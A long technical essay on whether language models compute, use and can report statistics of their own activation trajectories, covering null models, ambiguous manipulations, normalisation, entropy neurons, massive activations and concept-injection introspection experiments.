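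*The Dead Salmons* also answers several objections. It argues that many of the better methods proposed to solve the problem are themselves statistical controls, and that even if a network implements one true algorithm, the evidence must still favour that algorithm over its rivals.

### A ladder of null models for a trajectory

Four null models would test statistics of an activation trajectory, each preserving something different about the real run:

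| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes | What a different result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tokens | Every activation vector | Their order | The statistic comes from the set of values alone |
| Surrogate with the same spectrum | Mean, variance and power at each frequency | How the waves line up | The statistic comes from the spectrum alone |
| Untrained network on the same text | Text and architecture | Everything learned in training | The statistic comes from the text and architecture |
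| Another trained model on the same text | Text and general language processing | The writer's own weights | Any trained model reading the text would show it |

Shuffling is the easiest null model to reject. After a shuffle, the lag-1 autocorrelation of 2,000 norms will usually fall within about 0.04 of zero, so even a real value of 0.1 stands out. That difference shows only that the order of the tokens matters, which is expected for text. Shuffling cannot test the maximum norm or the standard deviation because it leaves both unchanged.

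Dadfar's claim is about differences between runs, so a researcher should apply each null model to all 50 Llama runs and recalculate the correlation with the "loop" counts. Shuffling would remove that correlation whatever caused it, even the length and repetition of the text.

### Why the same spectrum cannot test autocorrelation

To make a surrogate with the same spectrum, a researcher splits the series of norms into waves with a Fourier transform, gives each wave a random starting point, and adds them up again. The result has the same power at every frequency but no language model behind it. It might therefore seem a natural null model for autocorrelation. But the power spectrum already determines the autocorrelation:

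$$r_1^{\text{circ}} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} P_k\cos(2\pi k/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T-1} P_k}$$

The label "circ" means that the calculation also pairs the last norm with the first, as if the series formed a circle. For thousands of tokens, that extra pair has little effect. The starting points of the waves do not appear in the formula, so changing them cannot change the result.

The eight norms from the earlier example, in their smooth order, consist of a wave with one cycle and a much weaker wave with three. Turning the weaker wave upside down gives a surrogate:

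| | Norms | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 11 | 1.22 | 13 | 0.50 |
| Surrogate | 9.6, 11, 12.4, 12.4, 12.4, 11, 9.6, 9.6 | 11 | 1.22 | 12.4 | 0.50 |

Surrogates of Dadfar's 50 runs would have autocorrelations that correlate with the "loop" counts almost exactly as strongly as the real ones do, at 0.44. This would not be evidence against Dadfar, because the result would be the same whether or not Llama monitors its own processing. The same problem applies to low-frequency power and, apart from sampling error, to the Hurst exponent. Surrogates can still test the maximum norm, which changed in the example, and metastability, if each channel gets its own random starting points.

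Touboul and Destexhe recognized a similar problem in their own work. They first gave their unconnected neurons the firing rates of a simulated network and found power laws, but the power laws might have come from those rates. They therefore switched to a random rate generated independently of the network. Shinn and colleagues likewise built their artificial signals from the autocorrelation in real scans, so the signals can show what follows from autocorrelation but not what causes it. To explain autocorrelation, a null model has to generate it without copying it from the data.

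### Replaying the text through other networks

An untrained network does produce its own autocorrelation. It cannot write a coherent self-examination, but a researcher can feed it the text of Llama's runs and record its activations. If B random networks each give a correlation between the "loop" counts and their autocorrelations, the test in *The Dead Salmons* gives

$$p = \frac{1+\text{number of random networks with a correlation of at least }0.44}{B+1}$$

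With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. If many random networks reached 0.44, Llama's training would not be needed to explain the correlation. That result is quite possible if repetition causes the correlation, since even a random network gives similar vectors to the same words in similar contexts.

How the weights are randomized matters more for norms than for most other measurements. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, because a model's weights before training can be on a very different scale. Keeping the trained embeddings in some of the random networks would also be useful, because the embeddings may still account for much of the norm at the early layer Dadfar measured.

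If the untrained networks showed no correlation, learned language processing could still explain the one in the 70B model, and another trained model could test this. Llama 3.1 8B divides text into the same tokens as the 70B model, so their trajectories would line up token by token. If the "loop" counts predicted the smaller model's autocorrelation just as well, they would not be evidence of anything specific to the model that wrote the text. They could still track that model's activations, but only as they track those of any similar model processing the same text. A much weaker correlation in the smaller model would show that the larger model's weights matter, though the reason could be its size rather than self-monitoring.

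Replaying the text of a steered run through the same model without the steering vector would show how much of the change in the norms came from the text and how much from the vector. Replaying an ordinary run this way would only reproduce the same activations.

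## Whether the network uses the statistic

A statistic can differ from every null model and still have no effect on what the network does next. We say a network uses a statistic if changing the statistic changes some later part of the computation in the same way, no matter how the experimenter makes the change.

The last condition matters because an experimenter can change an autocorrelation only by altering activations, and many different alterations produce the same autocorrelation.

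### Changing an autocorrelation

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain the problem with an invented example about cholesterol. One kind, HDL, protects against heart disease, and another, LDL, causes it. Total cholesterol is medium when one kind is high and the other low, but the chance of heart disease is 10% if HDL is high and 80% if LDL is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because its effect depends on how one does it. A randomized trial would give a single figure for whichever drug the researchers used, and the data would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

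In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on the total. It is 10%, 30% or 80% when the total is low, medium or high, so both ways of reaching a medium total give 30%. But the chance of a different disease that depends on HDL alone would still differ between the two. Likewise, a network could use a statistic to set one later quantity, such as the confidence of its output, but not others.

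Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls the relation in the second version conditional irrelevance. In that version, HDL and LDL both affect heart disease, but once their total is fixed, the proportion of HDL makes no difference. He also compares two definitions of a cause. On the weaker one, X causes Y if at least one way of changing X changes Y. On the stricter one, every way of making a certain change in X must produce the same change in Y. Woodward regards neither as more correct, but the weaker one can't show whether the network uses autocorrelation, because any edit that changes the autocorrelation also changes individual activations, and some of those edits are bound to affect the output. The stricter definition has to hold only for some pair of values, so a network that reacted only when its autocorrelation rose from 0.5 to 0.8 would still meet it.

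Take the eight norms from the earlier example, and suppose an experimenter swaps the lengths of two vectors while keeping every vector's direction.

| Edit | Norms | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 0.50 |
| Swap lengths at tokens 2 and 4 | 10, 13, 12, 11, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 0.17 |
| Swap lengths at tokens 1 and 5 | 12, 11, 12, 13, 10, 11, 10, 9 | 0.17 |
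| Swap lengths at tokens 7 and 8 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 11, 9, 10 | 0.50 |

The mean, standard deviation and maximum are the same in every row. If a later quantity depends on the autocorrelation alone, both edits that lower it to 0.17 should change that quantity equally, and the edit that leaves it at 0.50 should have no effect. If the effect instead depends on which words the edited tokens belong to, the network is responding to individual activations. A real experiment would make hundreds of these edits to a long run, match them for size, and test whether the change in autocorrelation predicts the effect.

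### What normalisation hides

In models such as Llama and Qwen, RMSNorm hides the length of the residual stream from the layers that read it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the formula for a vector **h**:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

The result always has length √D. (The formula leaves out a learned weight for each component, which one can fold into the next matrix.) With two components, for example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). If F stands for an attention part or MLP, the updated vector is

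$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}))$$

A given output still turns a long vector less than a short one. If the output is perpendicular to **h**, the angle θ satisfies

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\lVert F\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}$$

A perpendicular output of length 10 turns a vector of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. The outputs of earlier layers therefore persist longer in a long vector than in a short one.

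This complicates any experiment that edits lengths. Suppose the experimenter doubles a vector of length 10. The next part of the network receives the same rescaled vector and produces the same output, but that output now turns the vector by 27 degrees instead of 45, so every later part receives a different input. A length edit therefore affects the network at the edited token whether or not it changes the autocorrelation, so the experiment needs edits that leave the autocorrelation unchanged.

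Later layers can also recover the norm indirectly. If one component is always 2 before normalisation, it becomes 0.2√D when the norm is 10 and 0.02√D when the norm is 100, so later layers can infer the norm from the normalised value.

### Neurons that control confidence

The clearest evidence that a network uses a scale comes from the last layer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that had large output weights but seemed to have little direct influence on the next token. After the final normalisation, a matrix converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Some directions, about a dozen out of 768 in GPT-2 Small, barely affect this matrix's output. The neurons, known as entropy neurons, write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer,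 so the final normalisation shrinks its other components, and all the logits shrink together.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 3, 1 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 84%. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 63%. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed. They then repeated this with the divisor of the final normalisation held at its original value. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, including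 LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

Even here, changing "the norm" is an ambiguous manipulation. An experimenter could double the length of the final vector in at least three ways:

| Change to the final vector | Effect on the logits |
|---|---|
| Double every component | None |
| Add length in directions the matrix ignores | All logits halve |
| Add length in the direction that favours one token | That token's logit rises relative to the others |

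The divisor meets the definition of use, given the part of the vector that the final matrix can read. If that part stays the same, a given amount of extra length reduces confidence equally in any direction the matrix ignores.

Stolfo and colleagues also examined repeated text, which is central to the deflationary explanation of Dadfar's correlations. They repeated passages of 100 tokens once each. GPT-2 Small became much more confident during the repeat, though one entropy neuron limited the increase. When they capped that neuron's activation at its average from the first pass, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%. Attention heads that detect repetition helped to activate the neuron. Repetition can therefore change a norm through an internal route. However, this happens in the last layer, while Dadfar measured Llama at layer 5 of 80.

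Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the components and then divides by their standard deviation. The researchers replaced this divisor with a constant in one normalisation after another, training the model a little more each time. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Medium, they found the same three entropy neurons as before, but fixing them at their average activation no longer affected the loss. The model had also become overconfident, and its average output entropy had fallen from 2.86 to 2.53. The extra training explains some of the change in the neurons, since it weakened their effect even in a model that kept its normalisation. The researchers suspect that the disabled neurons are not the only cause of the overconfidence.

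Removing normalisation made the GPT-2 models only slightly worse overall. On a filtered set of test texts, their loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best comparison model, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. But on the unfiltered texts, the largest model's average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, because it failed badly on a few of them. The medians were nearly equal. The original GPT-2 models use the divisor to control their confidence, even though further training can make them perform almost as well without it.

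### Massive activations

In many models, a few components determine almost the whole norm at certain tokens. These massive activations can be thousands of times larger than a typical component. They usually occur at the first token, and sometimes at a full stop or line break.

A single massive activation can dominate a summary statistic. Suppose 1,999 tokens have norms of about 10, with a standard deviation of 1 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5, and the first token has a norm of 1,000. The whole series then has a standard deviation of about 22 and an autocorrelation close to zero. Anyone computing these statistics has to check for such tokens first.

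The problem could arise at the layers Dadfar recorded. According to Sun and colleagues, massive activations appear in the early layers and disappear near the end. In Qwen2.5 14B, they appear in the fifth of 48 layers. Dadfar measured the 32-billion-parameter version at layer 8 of 64, probably just after they appear. Recording only the tokens the model generates would avoid the spike at the start of the prompt, but not one at a later line break.

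After normalisation, tokens with massive activations give later layers almost identical inputs. If one component is 1,000 and all the others together have length 10, the others make up only about 1% of the rescaled vector's length. Sun and colleagues therefore compare massive activations to fixed parameters of the model. Massive activations help to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they contain.

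*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that setting massive activations to zero badly damages a model, but setting them to their average over many texts makes almost no difference. The network therefore depends on these activations being large but hardly at all on how they vary, and only that variation could correlate with how often a model writes a particular word.

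Their own explanation is that massive activations protect a network against small disturbances. A simple neuron switches on when its input crosses a threshold. A very large component can keep the input far from the threshold, so a slight change to the text's representation doesn't switch the neuron on or off. In a small GPT model, zeroing the four largest activations reduced accuracy from 63% to 26%. The share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack, a small change designed to alter them, fell from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect on either figure. But zeroing the largest ones also removes the constant the model relies on and enlarges everything else after normalisation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

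Researchers disagree about whether massive activations are needed. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and added a second normalisation to the output of each attention and MLP block. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8. They conclude that massive activations are a by-product of the usual design.

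*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion using small models with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and one for the answer. Massive activations appeared even in the answer stream, which should not need them if they arise only because a single stream has to do both jobs. However, the answer stream accumulates material from the working stream, and the outlier was in the same component of both, so the model may have copied it from the working stream.

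*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that networks use scale in their middle layers too. The paper is about residual sinks, which are components that are large at most tokens. RMSNorm's learned weight for such a component can be as low as 0.006, compared with an average of about 1. The component therefore increases the divisor and shrinks all the others while contributing almost nothing itself, much as an entropy neuron does.

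Qiu and colleagues then interfered with this rescaling in models with 2 billion parameters. Training failed when they capped activations at 100, and a cap of 1,000 made the final loss slightly worse (1.970 instead of 1.964). In models whose attention already had a gate that could rescale its output, they added another gate after each RMSNorm. This reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and slightly lowered the loss, from 1.957 to 1.951. These results suggest that networks benefit from being able to rescale their activations, and that large components are one of several ways to do it. That would explain why Sun and colleagues could suppress massive activations without harm.

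### The synergistic core

The scales in these experiments all belong to single tokens. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied how activations change from token to token, and followed this with experiments on the model itself. They recorded the norm of each attention head's output at every token of a 100-token response. For each pair of heads, they then measured how much the two norms at one token reveal about the two norms at the next:

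$$I\left(X^1_t, X^2_t;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}\right)$$

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one set of values reduces uncertainty about another. Some of this information is redundant, meaning that either head provides it alone, and some is synergistic, meaning that only the two together provide it. For example, if two people each toss a coin, you need both results to know whether the coins match.

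Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads by how synergistic their relations with other heads were. The most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the most redundant were in the early and late layers. They found this pattern in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model, where they studied expert modules instead of heads. In Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

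They then tested whether the synergistic heads matter. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the model's output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant ones. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads improved mathematics scores more than updating the redundant half or a random half. Training on worked solutions showed no such difference.

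Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the synergistic core is not merely a by-product, and Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call it "causally necessary" for tasks that require integrating information. But the experiments tested the heads rather than the statistic, since disabling a head removes everything it does. The researchers used the synergy score to choose which heads to disable, and the results show that the score is useful for identifying which heads matter.

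The score may also work partly because it picks out heads in the middle layers. Damage to those layers might hurt mathematics more regardless of the heads' synergy, and the random heads came from the whole model. Comparing synergistic heads with less synergistic ones in the same layer would separate the two explanations.

To test synergy itself, an experimenter would have to change the relation between two heads while keeping both working. One could rescale one head's output so that its norm at each token equals its original norm a few tokens earlier. The head would keep the direction of its output and almost the same set of norms, but their relation to the other head's norms would change. Rescaling also directly changes how much the head adds to the residual stream, so the experiment would need control edits that rescale the head just as much but preserve the synergy, as with the swaps of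 lengths above. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that the norm is a simplification, since it ignores the direction of a head's output.

### What it would take to compute an autocorrelation

A network could use the lag-1 autocorrelation of its norms if it computed that figure, or something close to it. Over a long run,

$$r_1 \approx \frac{\overline{n_t n_{t-1}} - \bar n^2}{\overline{n_t^2} - \bar n^2}$$

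where the bars are averages over the tokens so far. A transformer has parts that could carry out each step:

1. A component with a constant value gives later layers a feature that depends on the norm, because normalisation shrinks it more when the norm is larger.
2. An attention head that looks at the previous token copies that token's norm feature to the current one. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend to the previous token in small transformers.
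3. The MLP multiplies the two features. In Llama and Qwen, each MLP takes two sets of readings from its input, passes one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiplies the two sets together:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{\mathbf h}) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf h})\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf h}\right)$$

4. An attention head in a higher layer that attends equally to all earlier tokens averages the products. It can average the norms and their squares too.

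The tilde marks the normalised input, and ⊙ multiplies matching components. Sun and colleagues found that in the layers that create massive activations, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged for the affected tokens, so the MLP computes nearly an exact product. Another MLP could approximate the subtraction and division. The whole computation might fit into two or three layers, and Llama 70B has 75 layers above the one Dadfar measured.

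The calculation would have to be fairly precise. If the norms average 11 with a standard deviation of 1.22 and an autocorrelation of 0.5, the average product of neighbouring norms is 121.75 and the square of the mean is 121. The difference is only 0.75, so a 1% error in the average product would be larger than the signal. A network could reduce this problem by subtracting a running average from each norm before multiplying.

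It is also unclear why training would produce such a circuit. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the next token. Detecting repetition helps, but the heads that Stolfo and colleagues studied already do this by finding earlier occurrences of the same text and attending to what came next. The autocorrelation of the norms would be a much vaguer signal, since it doesn't show which words recur.

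A transformer could compute its own autocorrelation, but the evidence that networks use scale concerns single tokens. Entropy neurons and residual sinks change the normalization divisor at one token without comparing it with the previous token's. In the synergy study, the researchers compare tokens in their own analysis, which doesn't show that the network does.

To look for the circuit, a researcher could train a probe to read the running autocorrelation from a higher layer, using texts that are about equally repetitive. Success would show only that the information is present there. The researcher would next edit lengths at the lower layer. If the circuit exists, edits that lower the autocorrelation equally should lower the probe's reading equally, whichever tokens they alter. The researcher could then disable the heads that carry this information and see whether the edits still affect the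 output in the same way.

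## Whether the model can read the statistic

Even if a network used a statistic, the model might be unable to report it. Researchers have tested what models can report about their activations mainly by teaching a model from examples to label its activations, or by disturbing the activations and checking whether the model detects the change.

### Labels made from a model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to language models. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each followed by a score of 0 or 1. The prompt described this as a score of "the activation of your brain". After up to 256 examples, the model had to score a new sentence.

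To calculate the score, they averaged the activation vectors over the T tokens of a sentence, measured how far the average extended along a chosen direction **w**, and compared the result with the median θ:

$$a = \mathbf{w}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{h}_t, \qquad \text{score} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{if } a<\theta\end{cases}$$

The value *a* is a simple summary statistic of the sentence's trajectory. Unlike autocorrelation, it doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, so a single attention head could approximate it.

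One of the directions came from a classifier that separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components of the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose with the number of examples. It was highest for the moral direction, and higher for components that explained more of the variance. But it stayed well below the accuracy of a classifier with direct access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that a model can monitor only a small part of its activation space.

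Their numerical estimate comes from a related task, in which the model had to produce activations that matched a given score. For each component, they divided the effect of prompts that targeted it by those prompts' average effect on all the tested components. The ratio was above 1 for components up to the 32nd and below 1 for the 128th and 512th. They therefore estimate that the model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of 4,096 in the 8B model. They say only that the number of dimensions it can report is much lower than the full dimensionality.

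### Predicting the labels from the input

A model could also have learned the scores by noticing which kinds of sentence received a 1. Singh and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on the sentences' token embeddings, which are the input to the first layer and so contain no information about what the model computed from the sentences. With the same number of examples, these classifiers predicted scores for the first principal component about as well as Llama did.

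Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a related experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The prompt suggested a false answer where the model had learned the true one, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three labels described how strongly its activations favoured the fact it had learned. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common label. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of "France" and the false answer was right 57% of the time.

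In another control, they shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier that defines the direction. The new direction still described the model's activations but was no longer related to morality. Llama's accuracy fell nearly to what it would get by always giving the more common score.

This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because an arbitrary direction is hard to learn from a few hundred examples even with full access to the activations. Suppose the activations vary equally in D dimensions, and an observer estimates the direction from N examples by comparing the average activation for each score. The angle α between the estimated and true directions, and the observer's accuracy, are approximately

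$$\cos\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi + D/N}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

With 256 examples, the observer would be right about 56% of the time in 4,096 dimensions and 79% of the time in 100 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, but a direction fitted to random labels may lie outside them. A model that could read its activations perfectly might therefore also do little better than guessing. The fair comparison is with a classifier that learns from the activations, using the same examples. The token-embedding result doesn't have this weakness and is enough to show that Ji-An's scores don't require privileged access.

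### Feedback on a fixed sentence

Aoki and colleagues removed the clues in the text by telling a model to write the same neutral sentence on every turn. They also told it to maximize a score between 0 and 100, without explaining that the score came from a probe on its activations, such as one that distinguished positive from negative sentiment. After 50 turns, they compared sessions that rewarded a high probe reading with sessions that rewarded a low one.

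The experiment covered four models, three kinds of probe and five layers. In 45 of 120 tests, either the probe reading or the model's own description of the sentence shifted significantly in the rewarded direction. All effects were small (below 0.5 standard deviations for the probe), and 24 of the 45 came from the sentiment probe. In the sentiment sessions, readings rose even when the scores were random.

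The scores themselves could explain some of the sentiment results. The model reads them as text, and a long run of high scores may act like praise and make its activations more positive. Rewarding a high reading would then appear to work whenever the reading was already high, even if the model had no access to it.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can control their activations, which may be harder than reporting them. They acknowledge that failure doesn't rule out the ability. Ji-An and colleagues had also held the text fixed, by inserting a ready-made sentence as the model's reply. The effects were much smaller than when the model wrote its own sentence, and close to zero in early layers. Aoki and colleagues suggest that even these effects may come from the sentence the model was preparing to write before the researchers replaced it.

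### Injecting a concept

Concept injection makes a model's activations differ from what the text alone would produce. An experimenter records the model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracts the average for other words, and steers the model with the resulting vector. The experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether it detects one. Lindsey reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, with almost no false alarms.

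Because the injected vector can prompt the right word by itself, later researchers have focused on whether the model really detects the injection, and whether it identifies the concept or only detects that something is unusual. Detecting only a disturbance would be disappointing as self-knowledge about thoughts, but it is the more relevant ability for summary statistics, because the size of a disturbance is a physical property of the activations, like their norm.

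Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, first asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer yes or no to whether it detected an injection. They compared the logits of the two answers and counted any shift towards "yes" from the model's usual preference as a detection. By this measure, the model detected 97% of the strongest injections at the first layer. But the same injections shifted the model towards "yes" about as much on unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment (3.22, against 3.19 for the detection question). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999.

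Lindsey had also asked unrelated questions and found that the models did not answer "yes" more often, but counting answers can miss a shift toward "yes". Suppose a model's logit for "no" is 8 higher than its logit for "yes" on an obvious factual question, but only 1 higher on the detection question. If an injection shifts both differences by 4 toward "yes", the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8% on the factual question and from 27% to 95% on the detection question.

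*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, compares the logit shifts in 14 open models. On average, injection moved the detection question only 0.013 further towards "yes" than the factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. The difference in individual models ranged from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one. Because the models vary this much, an interval that treats the 14 models as a sample would extend at least 1 on either side of the average. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether a given model, or models in general, can detect injections.

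The post has stronger evidence on content. Its author injected one concept, such as "masquerades", and asked the model whether it detected a thought about another, such as "oceans". No model was significantly more likely to say "yes" when the question named the injected concept. The author argues that injection makes models less certain, which moves a confident "no" towards "yes". In several models, injection also moved confident "yes" answers towards "no", for example when the model was asked whether the Earth is round.

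Lederman and Mahowald (2026) likewise concluded that detection doesn't depend on content. Singh and colleagues write that the models in that study noticed something was wrong but could not reliably name the concept, and instead gave common words such as "apple".

Singh and colleagues then tested whether models can tell a disturbance in their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials they changed only the text, adding instructions such as "You are obsessed with X". Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which had detected real injections, often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered text manipulation as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell it from injection.

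### Locating a disturbance and judging its strength

A general shift towards "yes" cannot help a model choose between sentences. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which it was. The best accuracy was 88%, at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. At layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% of the time for 2 and 6. They repeated every comparison with the strengths swapped, so a preference for one position couldn't explain the result.

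Both abilities disappeared when they injected the vector later in the network. Accuracy on the strength comparison averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to the model needing many layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, they read off the answer that each later layer favoured. This answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance faded. The residual stream vector also tends to be shorter in early layers, so an injected vector of fixed length disturbs it more there, which could explain part of the difference between layers.

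Of these experiments, the strength comparison comes closest to testing whether a model can report a physical quantity. But it lacks the control that undermined the yes-or-no result. At the layer after the injection, every attention head shifted its attention towards the disturbed sentence, so the model might name that sentence when asked which one has almost any property. An experimenter could check this by keeping the injections and asking which sentence is the most formal. If the model still chose the disturbed sentence, it would be reporting what drew its attention, without representing it as a disturbance.

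### Evidence for more than a general disturbance

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the injected vector before asking the model about it. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and the text of that exchange was the same in every trial. Any later effect of the steering had to come through attention to those earlier tokens.

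With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how such information could reach later tokens, the probability rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The probability changed by less than 0.2 percentage points on factual questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection therefore seems to affect uncertain answers in general.

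The model also retained information about the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a numbered list, which they shuffled to prevent it from favouring a number. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits of information. They measured 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. They acknowledge that the concept may have persisted in the activations and influenced the choice without the model recognizing that anyone had injected it.

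Random noise of the same length as the concept vector had almost no effect on the answers. This matters for statistics of the norm because a random vector also lengthens an activation. If the model had been reacting to length alone, the noise should have affected the answers about as much as the concept vector did. The comparison is fair only if the noise keeps the same direction across all 22 steered layers, because 22 vectors of length 1 add up to a length of 22 if they point the same way, but to only about 4.7 if their directions are independent.

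The effect depends heavily on the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Telling Qwen that researchers had changed its weights worked about as well as correctly telling it that they had changed its activations. This suggests Qwen could not tell what kind of intervention had occurred, which fits Singh and colleagues' results.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit that Gemma 3 27B uses to detect injections. The model detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts and never reported one when there was none. The researchers found "gate" features in later layers that normally push the answer towards "no". Many features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in particular directions and suppress these gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal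 activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model named the concept, when given the beginning of a "yes" answer, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detecting an injection and identifying the concept therefore rely largely on different mechanisms.

The most important gate was most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger, even when the experimenters reversed the vector's direction. The gate therefore tracks something like the size of a disturbance. But it doesn't simply measure the vector's length, because the model detected some concepts almost every time and others never, and Macar and colleagues ruled out differences in vector length as the explanation.

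This circuit seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma, which had no chat training, reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one. In another model, false alarms disappeared only after training that contrasted preferred answers with rejected ones.

These results are hard to explain by a general shift towards "yes", at least in Gemma. Singh and colleagues reply that the circuit could be an ordinary detector of unusual input that also responds to changed activations. A detector of abnormal activations might also miss differences in summary statistics. An injection pushes activations away from their normal range, but a run with an autocorrelation of 0.5 may be as normal as one with 0.2.

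### How a question changes the state it asks about

Researchers also ask models to rate their internal states with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 conversations of ten turns. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating, such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before continuing the conversation.

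They read each probe over the model's previous reply, at the start of its answer to the rating question, and, for comparison, at the start of its next ordinary reply. The rating question moved the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations relative to the ordinary reply. A question about the length of the model's previous reply moved it just as far, so the effect doesn't come from asking about feelings.

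The rating mostly reflected the state after the question:

| When they read the probe | Model–state pairs with a significant positive association | Variance in the rating that the probe explained in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 13 of 32 | 2.0% |
| After the question | 19 of 32 | 13.6% |

Both percentages would be lower if they included the remaining pairs. The later reading also comes from the step that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give.

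The ratings did, however, depend partly on internal states, since steering a model along a probe's direction changed its rating as expected in 25 of the 32 pairs. But the rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the state being rated in only nine. A happiness rating could therefore be more strongly associated with interest than with happiness.

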